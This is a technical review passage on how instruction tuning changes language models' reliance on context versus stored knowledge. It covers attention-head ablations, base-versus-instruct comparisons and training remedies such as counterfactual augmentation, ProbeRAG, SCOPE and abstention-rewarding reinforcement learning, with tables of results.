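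The phrasing of the prompt had a very large effect on how often instruct models answered from memory. When the context gave a false capital, the post-trained version of Qwen3-14B never answered from memory if the prompt ended in a question and "A:". It did so in 71% of cases when it had to complete "The capital of Poland is", and in 95% when that sentence began with "Of course". Pandere and colleagues' terse prompts are unfinished sentences and their coherent ones include a question, so some of the difference between the two columns may come from the phrasing. Adding the question to the terse sentence would test this.

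The terse prompt may also measure the model's tendency to repeat text. A base model continues documents, and a document may well repeat a statement it has just made, in the same words. So a base model could write "basketball" without treating the first sentence as information about Messi. Later training could reduce this repetition without changing how the model uses a passage to answer a question.

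### Memory heads and context heads

Pandere and colleagues also wanted to know what had changed inside the models. They built on *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024), in which Jin, Cao and colleagues gave models prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome", followed by a question about the capital. In the middle and later layers, some attention heads retrieved the stored answer, "Paris", and others copied "Rome" from the prompt. Jin and colleagues called the first kind *memory heads* and the second *context heads*.

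To measure how much a single head contributes to the context's answer, they used a technique called *path patching*:

1. They run the model on the conflicting prompt and record the output of every head.
2. They replace "Rome" with a token that stands for an unknown word, run the model again and record the outputs.
3. They return to the original prompt and hold every head at its output from step 1, except for the one under study, which gets its output from step 2.

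If the model now favours "Rome" over "Paris" by a smaller margin, the head was helping to bring "Rome" from the prompt into the answer.

Jin and colleagues switched off attention heads that favored one source of answers over the other. On questions about capitals, switching off the heads that favored the context raised the average rate of remembered answers in eight models from 49.7% to 93.7%. Switching off the heads that favored memory raised the average rate of answers from the context from 50.3% to 88.8%. Switching off the heads identified with questions about capitals also worked for questions about languages and continents.

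Whether a head favours memory or the context can depend on the prompt, so the two labels don't always divide heads cleanly. In a small Gemma model, Li, Chen and Tong switched off heads one at a time and picked the four whose removal most increased the probability of a false capital after a terse sentence. Removing two of these four lowered that probability after a coherent passage. For one of them, removal raised the probability by 0.13 after the sentence and lowered it by 0.17 after the passage.

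### Whether training replaced the heads

Instruction tuning could change a model's answers by making different heads important, which Pandere and colleagues call *rewiring*, or by changing how strongly the same heads act, which they call *gating*. To distinguish the two, they scored each head by how much a small change in its output would alter

$$L = \text{logit}_{\text{context}} - \text{logit}_{\text{memory}}$$

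A logit is a token's score before the softmax, so $L$ measures the model's preference for the context's answer. They then compared the most important heads in the base model, $A$, with those in the instruct model, $B$:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two lists of ten heads share eight, they contain twelve different heads, so the overlap is $8/12 = 0.67$. The researchers had decided in advance that they would interpret an overlap above 0.6 as gating and one below 0.3 as rewiring.

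One analysis averaged the overlaps for memory heads and context heads, giving 0.74 for Llama, 0.60 for Qwen and 0.82 for Gemma. Qwen's average only just reaches the threshold, and the overlap for its memory heads alone, 0.54, falls between the ranges for the two verdicts. The overlap for the ten most important heads overall was 0.67 to 0.82 for terse sentences and 0.67 to 1.00 for coherent passages, which supports gating more clearly.

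Two random lists would have almost no heads in common, so these overlaps can't be chance. But an instruct model starts from its base model's weights, so some overlap is likely after almost any moderate amount of further training. A comparison with other fine-tuned versions of the same base model would show whether 0.60 is high or low.

The evidence is weaker for the connections between parts of the model. Among the 50 most important connections, the overlap between the base and instruction-tuned versions was 0.61 for Llama, 0.54 for Gemma and 0.39 for Qwen. Pandere and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning preserved Llama's connections, but leave the question open for Gemma and Qwen.

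### Switching off the heads

A head may have a high score without influencing what the model writes, so the researchers also replaced the outputs of the five most important context heads with their averages over many prompts. This removed the information these heads carried about the current prompt. The last column of the table divides the reported fall by the original rate.

| Model | Version | Follows the terse sentence | Fall without five context heads | Share of the original rate lost |
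|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Base | 67.5% | 31 points | 46% |
| Llama | Instruct | 26.3% | 10 points | 38% |
| Qwen | Base | 64.5% | 41 points | 64% |
| Qwen | Instruct | 22.0% | 12 points | 55% |
| Gemma | Base | 87.0% | 83 points | 95% |
| Gemma | Instruct | 36.9% | 34 points | 92% |

Doing the same to five randomly chosen heads from the upper half of the network changed the rate by 3 points or less on average, so the effect is specific to the selected heads. The effect is much smaller in points in the instruct models because they started from a lower rate, but the relative change is similar in both versions of each model. This is good evidence that context heads have much the same function before and after instruction tuning.

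Memory heads had less influence. Switching off five of them made the models follow the sentence more often, by 4 to 25 points, but in both Llama models the increase was within the range seen when randomly selected heads were switched off.

Pandere and colleagues go further and say that tuning reduces context reliance by reweighting these heads towards memory. The ablations don't establish this, because a head can be necessary in both versions without being the cause of the difference between them. The researchers also gave each head an index of its role,

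$$S = \frac{c - m}{|c| + |m|}$$

where $c$ and $m$ are how strongly it pushes the model towards the context's answer and the remembered one. The index runs from −1 for a pure memory head to +1 for a pure context head. On average it changed by −0.009 in Llama, +0.003 in Qwen and −0.046 in Gemma, which is very little beside a fall of 41 to 50 points in context reliance. The average may hide larger changes in a few heads. The index also can't detect a head that becomes weaker overall, because halving both $c$ and $m$ leaves $S$ the same.

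The fall could also start in earlier layers, which supply the input to these heads. A direct test would be to copy the context heads' outputs from the base model into the instruct model. If the instruct model then completed the sentence with "basketball" as often as the base model does, the changed outputs of these heads would be enough to explain the fall.

Pandere and colleagues also expect methods that steer a base model through its attention heads to work on its instruct version. The similar effects in the table make this plausible, though Li, Chen and Tong found that the effects of such interventions are not simply additive. With coherent passages, removing the three most helpful heads raised the probability of the remembered answer from 0.03 to 0.24, but removing ten raised it only to 0.14.

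### More models and more ways to state a falsehood

In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) compared base and instruct models with 1 to 30 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families. They phrased each of 3,462 false facts in 19 ways, including as a plain assertion, a rumour, a command and an appeal to authority.

After each statement, they asked two yes-or-no questions. If the statement was that London is the capital of France, a model agreed with the context only if it answered "no" to whether Paris is the capital and "yes" to whether London is. The opposite pair of answers counted as memory. Asking both questions matters because some models tend to answer "no" to any question. The researchers used only facts for which a model answered both questions correctly without the false statement, and excluded two of their 18 models because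 too few facts qualified. Their *context-following rate* is the number of answers that agree with the context divided by the number that agree with either the context or memory. It equals one minus the memorization ratio of Longpre and colleagues.

In most comparisons, the base model followed the false statement at least as often as its instruct version. The difference was particularly large for the 3- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. The main exception was Qwen3-8B, whose instruct version followed the context 18.1% more often than the base model.

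Fouilhé and colleagues also found that post-training had opposite effects in different models. Averaged over six kinds of fact, it made Qwen3 models answer from memory 12.7 percentage points less often, with a drop of 23.3 points in the 8-billion-parameter model. In the Instruct versions of Mistral's Ministral-3, it raised the rate by 20.9 points. Mistral also released Reasoning versions. On questions about capitals, these gave the remembered answer 13.8 points less often than the base models, while the Instruct versions gave it 41.4 points more often. Whether post-training raises or lowers the rate therefore depends on how the developer does it.

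### A wrong memory and a real document

These tests use false statements to contradict correct memories. Users who supply a document more often want it to correct something the model has wrong. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) tested this case in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*. They asked models questions from six datasets, kept those that the models answered wrongly from memory, and asked them again with a real document that contained the correct answer.

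Both models rarely repeated their wrong answers. Llama-2-7B did so in 0.4% to 3.4% of cases, depending on the dataset, and the larger Mixtral model in 0.1% to 6.2%. These rates aren't directly comparable with those for terse false sentences, because the prompt told the models to take the answer from the document, and a mistaken answer is probably easier to override than the fact that Messi plays football.

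The remaining errors tended to occur when the model's wrong answer from memory also appeared in the document. For example, one question asks who the main performer was at a Super Bowl halftime show. The document says that Coldplay headlined it, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests, and the model's wrong answer from memory was "Beyoncé". For Llama-2-7B, having the wrong answer in the document raised the chance of repeating the mistake by 4 to 11 percentage points. Kortukov and colleagues call this effect *parametric bias*.

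They confirmed it by inserting the wrong answer into the prompt after the words "Unrelated text". On questions from SQuAD, Llama-2-7B then repeated its mistake in 12.0% of cases instead of 0.4%. Replacing the beginning of the wrong answer in the document with a space made the mistake less common but rarely increased the number of correct answers, so some of these questions were probably hard for the models to answer from the document.

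The bias may arise because memory influences which of several names in a text the model copies, as in the image-labelling model of Singh and colleagues. When Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL a prompt containing both "The capital of France is Paris" and the same sentence with "Rome", it gave the remembered answer 97.6% of the time. It seemed to copy "Paris" from the prompt and no longer retrieve it from memory. Kortukov and colleagues tested only chat and instruct models, so their results don't show whether instruction tuning strengthens or weakens this bias.

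### Lost context reliance or justified doubt

The drop with terse sentences may mean that instruct models have become worse at using the context they are given. Pandere and colleagues prefer a more favourable explanation. They think a model that knows Messi plays football is right to doubt a false, unsupported sentence about him when the prompt doesn't instruct it to accept the sentence as true.

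When the passages were coherent, the instruct models still gave the passage's answer in 88% to 99% of cases, although they must have known many of the true answers. They could not have done this if they had stopped using context, so the results are evidence against a general loss of context reliance.

A smaller loss is still possible, but it would be hard to see in rates close to 100%. It would be easier to see in the *odds*, the number of times a model follows the context for each time it doesn't. With the terse sentence, Llama's odds fell from 2.1 to 0.36, about a sixth of their earlier value. With the passage, they fell from 58 to 21, just over a third. Tuning may have weakened the influence of both kinds of context, but the passage's influence was still strong enough that Llama usually followed it. In Qwen, the loss is visible without calculating odds, since the base model followed every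 passage and the instruct model failed to follow about one in eight.

The passages also count against the idea that the models' doubt is justified, because they are just as false as the sentences. A detailed report can reasonably get more weight than a bare assertion when the subject is obscure. But if a model knows that Moscow is the capital of Russia, no amount of detail about a royal palace should persuade it that the capital is Tokyo. The instruct models seem to react more to how a text presents a claim than to whether the claim is true. Pandere and colleagues point out that this gives some protection against a one-line falsehood planted in a prompt, but almost none against a well-written one.

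Du and colleagues found a similar mixture of sensible and odd reactions. Averaged over all their models, appeals to authority were unusually persuasive, and hedged claims and reports of someone else's belief were unusually unpersuasive. But models were also easier to persuade with commands, emotional appeals and the tone of an adult talking to a small child, none of which is evidence. These averages combine base and instruct models, so they don't isolate the effect of instruction tuning.

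Goyal and colleagues' experiments suggest that at least some models really do lose context reliance, since it fell even when they told the model to answer only from the context. However, they measured a fall from a peak during training, not a difference between base and instruct models. In their published examples, context reliance ended near or above its starting value, whereas in the three pairs that Pandere and colleagues tested, it was far lower in the instruct model than in the base model. Part of this difference may come from the tests, because a base model can complete a sentence about Messi without first learning to answer questions, so it has less to gain from the early part of training.

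Testing short statements that are true but new to the model would help to separate the two explanations. For example, a message might say only that a shop has changed its opening hours or that a company has moved its headquarters. If an instruct model rejected such updates as often as it rejects the claim about Messi, this behavior would be of little use to someone who supplies current information. Pandere and colleagues acknowledge this risk but tested only false claims.

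### Everything that differs between a base and an instruct model

Before releasing an instruct model, developers often follow instruction fine-tuning with *preference training*, which raises the probability of responses that people or other models prefer, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful responses. If those people or models prefer true statements, preference training alone could teach a model to reject the claim that Messi plays basketball. Redundant passages in the fine-tuning data might then not have contributed to the fall from 67.5% to 26.3%.

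Outside researchers can't tell which training stage changed a model's behavior unless its developers release a version from each stage. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) notes that neither the data mixture nor the intermediate versions of Qwen 3 Instruct are available, whereas OLMo 3, an open model, has public versions saved after fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) compared such versions of the earlier OLMo 2. In its recall test, failures fell from 194 of 400 to 58 after fine-tuning, then changed little in the later stages (49 and 48). The test didn't involve knowledge conflicts, and the paper cautions that comparing released stages doesn't isolate the effect of any one training objective.

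Testing the same OLMo versions on Pandere and colleagues' terse sentences and coherent passages would show at which training stage, if any, a model starts to reject the terse sentences. But even if the change occurred during instruction fine-tuning, comparing released versions couldn't show which training examples caused it.

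## Changing the training data to restore context reliance

Goyal and colleagues tested three ways to keep training from making a model rely less on the context. They removed predictable examples, added counterfactual ones, and limited which weights training could change. Later researchers changed the training objective as well as the data.

### Counterfactual examples in instruction data

Goyal and colleagues added question-answering passages altered by the 2021 substitution procedure to Alpaca and TULU. The added examples equaled 10% of Alpaca's size and 1% of TULU's.

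On Alpaca, this clearly improved context reliance on the altered biographies but not on the quotations, and accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%. On TULU, context reliance improved only slightly on the biographies and still declined during training, while SQuAD accuracy did not change significantly.

In theory, counterfactual examples should work because answering from memory gives the wrong target. The one-layer model shows how much they might contribute. Let the context support its answer with strength $u$ and memory support a different one with strength $w$, and let $p_c$ and $p_m$ be the probabilities of the two answers. The push on attention to the context is then

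$$-\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{da} = u(1-p_c) + w\,p_m$$

Both terms are positive. With the strengths from the earlier worked case ($u=6$, $w=10$) and 90% of the attention on the context, the push is +1.97, compared with −0.57 for the redundant example about Einstein. Suppose that 20 of every 100 original examples are redundant in this way, for a total push of −11.4. Adding one counterfactual example per 100 (1%) would be far too little to offset this, but adding ten (10%) would be enough, since they contribute +19.7. These numbers are illustrative, and the experiment changed both the dataset and the share of added examples. Trying several shares on one dataset would show how much the share matters.

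The one-layer model doesn't explain why the quotations failed to improve. In that model, all contexts share a common direction, so learning to attend to one kind should help with every other. In a real model, training can reduce the loss on the added examples by teaching the narrower skill of copying a name from a passage when a question asks for one. The biographies require that skill, and a program had altered them with the same kind of name replacement as the added examples. The request to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" contains no passage or question. Goyal and colleagues report only these two tests of augmentation. The world facts would have been a useful intermediate case because they use passages but not simple substitutions.

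Goyal and colleagues attribute the 14-point loss on SQuAD to its passages agreeing with the truth, while the added examples discourage true answers. But a model that had learned only to follow passages shouldn't lose that much, because SQuAD's passages give the true answers. The model may instead have learned to avoid the answer it remembers whenever a question comes with a passage. Longpre and colleagues trained on both the original examples and altered copies, and accuracy on new questions with unaltered passages rose. When training includes both versions, a model gets the originals wrong if it avoids the remembered answer and the copies wrong if it repeats it. Goyal and colleagues describe adding only the altered versions, so adding the originals too would test whether their absence caused the loss.

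### Training only the query and key weights

The other remedy updates only the query and key matrices and freezes everything else, including the value matrices and feed-forward networks. If the frozen parts can't memorise the answers to context-critical examples, the model should need the context for longer.

This improved context reliance on the world facts but not on the biographies or quotations, and it can lower scores on the standard benchmarks. The theory gives a reason to expect only partial success, because Proposition 1 assumes a frozen value matrix and attention to the context still rises and then falls. Freezing the matrix blocks memorisation during fine-tuning, but the model keeps the facts it learned in pretraining, and training can still move attention towards them.

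It is less clear why results improved on the world facts but not on the biographies. The altered biographies still contain clues to the original person, such as Leonardo's birthplace, Vinci. A model that attends more to the passage also attends more to these clues, which could cancel the benefit.

The lower benchmark scores also make the gain hard to interpret. Goyal and colleagues attribute these scores to regularisation, meaning that training only attention limits how far the model can change. But a model that learns less from the instruction data may lose less context reliance for that reason alone. Comparing models with equal benchmark scores would show whether training only attention has a specific benefit. Uzunoglu and colleagues did find that it makes models depend more on the prompt, but their models also followed misleading text more often.

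### Finding the conflict before training on it

Both remedies treat every passage alike. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* presents ProbeRAG, a system that tries to identify which sentences contradict a model's memory and trains the model to attend to those. It works in three steps:

1. GPT-4o splits the retrieved text into single statements. A small encoder compares each one with the question, and the system keeps the most similar.
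2. A *probe*, a small classifier, reads the model's hidden state for each statement and predicts whether the statement conflicts with what the model has stored. The system puts markers around those that do.
3. Fine-tuning trains the model to give the right answer and to attend to the marked statements.

If a passage reports that the Afghan government has moved to Herat, the probe should mark that sentence and leave one about the earthquake's date unmarked. The training loss is

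$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}(1-\alpha_{ij})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss, $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ gives to the marked token $j$, and $P$ contains all such pairs in which $i$ does not come before $j$. $\lambda$ balances the two terms. Unlike the ordinary loss, the added term rewards attention to a conflicting statement even when the model could have produced the answer without it.

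The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly match the answer in the context. ConFiQA contains counterfactual passages, and FaithEval contains passages whose reasoning leads to a conflicting conclusion.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | With ProbeRAG | Qwen3-8B | With ProbeRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA, one-step questions | 49.0 | 91.7 | 64.2 | 94.3 |
| ConFiQA, several steps, one false fact | 41.3 | 87.0 | 55.1 | 89.0 |
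| ConFiQA, several steps, several false facts | 22.5 | 87.7 | 50.2 | 89.7 |
| FaithEval | 53.1 | 64.4 | 23.8 | 61.6 |
| SQuAD | 46.0 | 53.3 | 44.9 | 55.7 |

Some of the very large gains on ConFiQA don't require training. A prompting method called KRE raised Llama's score on the one-step questions from 49.0% to 74.7%, about 60% of ProbeRAG's gain, but on FaithEval it lowered the score from 53.1% to 12.1%. A remedy's effect can also depend heavily on the model. Context-DPO, which trains a model to prefer answers that follow the context, raised Llama's one-step score to 76.7% but left Qwen3's almost unchanged at 63.9%.

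The researchers based the probe on a t-SNE plot in which hidden states for agreeing and conflicting statements form separate clusters. They conclude that a linear boundary can separate them. Because t-SNE distorts distances to make clusters visible, the plot is weak evidence for this conclusion. The probe's accuracy is a better test, and the researchers report that the probe generalises from its training data to retrieved documents.

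Even an accurate probe may have learned to recognise false statements rather than conflicts with the model's memory. Its training data came from MQuAKE, a dataset for editing facts in models. The original facts served as agreeing statements and the edited facts as conflicting ones, so the conflicting statements were usually also false. A test with true statements that contradict a model's mistaken memory would show which of the two the probe detects.

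That test matters for users because the attention term gives extra weight to statements that contradict the model's memory. This helps when the document is newer than the model, but if someone has planted a falsehood in the document, the system marks it and directs the model's attention to it.

### Training a model to prefer grounded text

*SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to prefer a text grounded in its source over a similar text with unsupported details. In one example, a patient record lists a 45-year-old man with a persistent cough, pneumonia and treatment with antibiotics. A description that says he received amoxicillin is plausible, since doctors often prescribe it for pneumonia, but the record doesn't name the drug.

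Collecting such errors by hand is expensive, so SCOPE generates them. Duong and colleagues fine-tune a pretrained model on half of the dataset. For each example in the other half, they generate a flawed text by switching at random between two models. The fine-tuned model receives the source and supplies most of the words that keep the text on topic. The pretrained model continues the text with generally probable words, without access to the source. The resulting text is fluent and partly grounded in the source, with insertions from memory.

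Each training item thus consists of a source $c$, the dataset's reference text $y$ and the flawed text $y^-$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid c)}{p_0(y\mid c)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid c)}{p_0(y^-\mid c)}\right)$$

where $p_0$ is the model before this stage, $p_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly changes from $p_0$ count. The function $\sigma$ is here the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta = 1$, doubling the probability of the reference and halving that of the flawed text lowers the loss to 0.22.

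The loss also falls to 0.22 if the reference becomes half as probable and the flawed text an eighth as probable, because the loss depends only on the gap between them. Duong and colleagues observed this kind of failure when the pretrained model contributed too few words to the flawed text. The two texts were then so similar that training made both less probable, and the model began to repeat itself. When the pretrained model contributed too many words, the flawed texts were too easy to recognise and the model learned little. Results were best when the pretrained model supplied 40% to 60% of the tokens.

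Duong and colleagues tested the method on four datasets for turning tables or other structured data into sentences and three for summarization. On XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, Llama2-7B scored 65.1 on AlignScore, which measures how well the source supports a summary, compared with 56.3 after ordinary fine-tuning on the full data. Its ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with the reference summary, was 27.6, down from 34.9 with ordinary fine-tuning. Duong and colleagues suggest that the model had stopped imitating irrelevant patterns in the reference summaries. But copying more of the article's wording might also raise AlignScore and lower ROUGE-L.

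The human evaluation is small but easier to interpret. Five annotators compared 125 pairs of table descriptions. They preferred the one from SCOPE in 40.0% of cases and the one from ordinary fine-tuning in 15.2%, and rated the rest as equal. However, one measure of faithfulness fell from 93.4 to 91.6 for Llama2-13B on restaurant descriptions.

These tasks mainly test whether a model adds information that isn't in its source. They don't test what happens when a false statement in the source contradicts a fact the model remembers, so the results don't show whether SCOPE would make a model answer "Herat". The method also depends on the source supporting everything in the reference text. If a reference contains an unsupported detail, the loss still trains the model to prefer it, which is the same problem as the unsupported targets in the question-answering datasets of 2021 and 2022.

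### Passages without the answer

A model trained to answer from passages also needs training for cases where the passage doesn't contain the answer. RAFT, a 2024 method for adapting a model to the documents of one field, removes the document with the answer from some training examples but keeps the answer as the target. The model can then lower its loss on these examples only by memorising the answer, which trains it to answer without support from the context. The examples are meant to teach facts about the field for cases where the search finds the wrong document, and the main measure of success was the accuracy of answers in that field.

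Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, make the opposite choice and reward the model for saying "I don't know". Their test presents every question twice, once with a sufficient passage and once with a version that lacks the key information. All prompts tell the model to use only the passage. *Over-answering* is the share of insufficient passages for which the model answers, and *over-abstention* is the share of sufficient ones for which it declines. Of the 39 model configurations they tested, 35 had substantially more over-answering than over-abstention. Some of the answers given with insufficient passages were still correct, so the models must have recalled or guessed them.

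Zhang and colleagues then trained four instruct models with reinforcement learning. If the passage is insufficient to answer the question, the model receives +1 for abstaining and −1 for answering. If the passage is sufficient, the model receives +1 for the correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for abstaining.

One experiment changed only where the two kinds of passage came from. *Multi-hop* questions require facts from several passages, and *single-hop* questions require facts from one. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B in percent.

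| Training data | Multi-hop: over-answering | Multi-hop: over-abstention | Single-hop: over-answering | Single-hop: over-abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 56.6 | 6.5 | 45.4 | 6.0 |
| Multi-hop sufficient, single-hop insufficient | 63.4 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 61.7 |
| Single-hop sufficient, multi-hop insufficient | 3.3 | 95.6 | 83.2 | 1.1 |
| Both versions of each question | 18.1 | 10.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |

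When all sufficient passages came from one dataset, the model largely learned to answer questions that resembled those in that dataset and to decline the others. It could earn the reward without checking whether the passage contained the answer. Training on each question with both a sufficient and an insufficient passage removes this shortcut, because the question alone no longer predicts whether the model should answer.

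Accuracy across both versions of a question was highest when about half of the training passages were sufficient. When none were, the models abstained so often that this accuracy fell to zero. Both Llama models answered every question when trained only on sufficient passages.

The rewards explain why an even mix works best. Suppose one model reads the passage, always recognises whether it is sufficient, and answers 80% of the answerable questions correctly. Another model ignores whether the passage is sufficient and follows whichever fixed rule gives the higher reward.

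| Sufficient passages | Better fixed rule | Average reward for the rule | Average reward for reading | Gain from reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Always abstain | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 25% | Always abstain | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 50% | Always abstain | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 75% | Always answer | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 100% | Always answer | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

The figures are illustrative, but the pattern follows from the reward rule. Reading has the largest advantage when neither fixed rule works well.

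This training also improved answers under knowledge conflicts, although it included no counterfactual passages. On altered passages that contained an answer, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 29.6% to 47.0% after training on both versions of each question. The smaller Llama model improved from 18.2% to 46.4%, partly because it abstained less, while the two Qwen3 models gained less than four percentage points. The insufficient passages may explain these gains. On those passages, training penalises an answer from memory even when it is true, so the model can no longer earn the reward by recalling a fact without reading. This corrects for redundant passages without adding false statements to the training data.

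Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training doesn't affect general abilities, but some scores fell. After training on both versions, Qwen3-4B dropped from 34.9% to 31.0% on MMLU-Pro, and Llama-3.2-3B dropped from 31.8% to 25.3% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Other scores rose, and GPQA-Diamond is small enough that chance could explain much of the drop there.

### When restored context reliance becomes excessive

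A test that counts every answer from the passage as correct can't detect a model that follows passages too much. Suppose a passage and a model's memory disagree, and one of them is right. Always following the passage works well if the passage is right in 90% of such cases, but if it is right in only 30%, the model would do better to answer from memory, which would be right in the other 70%. A model relies on context too much when it follows passages that are less reliable than its memory, or when it follows them on a task that calls for the model's own knowledge.

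Sun and colleagues measured how much following the context hurts performance on tasks that need stored knowledge. As described earlier, GPT-5.2 often gave the answer from a plausible passage when the task required the answer from memory. None of the models they tested had received extra training to follow context. Such training would probably make this error more common. They also tested tasks that require both sources, such as comparing a new document with established knowledge. The correct response on these tasks reports the disagreement between the two, so a model fails if it gives only the passage's answer or only its own.

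In another experiment, Sun and colleagues added an explanation of why the passage contradicts the usual answer. This improved performance on tasks that required the passage but reduced it on tasks that required memory. Repeating the passage until the prompt was equally long helped about as much or more on the passage tasks and did less harm on the memory tasks. A remedy that requires training should therefore at least outperform repetition. However, when the model still made errors with the repeated passage, it tended to give whichever answer appeared more often in the prompt.

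A prompt can also tell a model which source to use. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 100 questions, each paired with a false one-sentence document. One prompt told the models to use only the document. The other told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often they gave the document's answer.

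| Model | Told to use the document | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 70.8% |

Three of the models switched sources almost completely, which a fixed increase in context reliance would not achieve. But the test was easy, because the false answers were drawn at random from the same category and some were absurd, such as an Assyrian king as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 followed implausible passages far less often than plausible ones, so the low rates may not hold for a well-written document. The test also included questions the models couldn't answer from memory. On a larger set of similar questions, DeepSeek V3 answered 39.6% correctly without a document, which may explain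 part of its high rate.

The paper's discussion of safety also misstates a result from another experiment, in which models first gave their own answer and then saw a sentence contradicting it. It reports that GPT-5.5 followed the sentence 94.6% of the time on well-known facts, but the paper's results give that rate for obscure facts and 71.0% for well-known ones. The error exaggerates how easily a false document overrides a fact the model knows well.

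Measuring how much a model relies on context is harder when another model grades the answers. Sun and colleagues switched most of their tasks to multiple choice because GPT-4o, as a grader, was biased against answers that contradicted its own knowledge. Zhang and colleagues used a model to classify responses as correct, wrong or abstaining. In their test, Qwen3.6-27B, a 2026 model, reasoned before answering and got 89.6% of questions right with original passages but only 54.2% with counterfactual ones. If their judge had a similar bias, it may have marked some answers wrong even though they followed the passage. Training the judge to follow the supplied text more closely could reduce this bias, but might also make the judge easier to mislead with a persuasive answer.

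The table compares the remedies. Their gains come from different tests and can't be ranked against each other.

| Remedy | Target | Gain | Cost or failure | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual augmentation (Goyal and colleagues) | Answers from memory when the context differs | Higher context reliance on biographies with 10% added to Alpaca | SQuAD accuracy 76% → 62%, no gain on quotations | Alpaca and TULU |
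| Training only query and key weights (Goyal and colleagues) | Memorisation during fine-tuning | Higher context reliance on world facts | Can lower benchmark scores, no gain on biographies or quotations | Three sets of knowledge conflicts |
| Latent probing (*Beyond Black-Box Interventions*) | Statements that contradict memory | One-step ConFiQA questions 49.0% → 91.7% (Llama-3.1-8B) | Extra processing of every document, more attention to planted falsehoods | Open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters |
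| SCOPE (Duong and colleagues) | Details missing from the source | AlignScore on XSum 56.3 → 65.1 (Llama2-7B) | ROUGE-L on XSum 34.9 → 27.6 | Descriptions of structured data and summaries, no direct test of knowledge conflicts |
| Sufficient and insufficient passages for each question (Zhang and colleagues) | Answers without evidence | Multi-hop over-answering 56.6% → 18.1% (Llama-3.1-8B) | Multi-hop over-abstention 6.5% → 10.6%, lower scores on some general benchmarks | Four instruct models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters |
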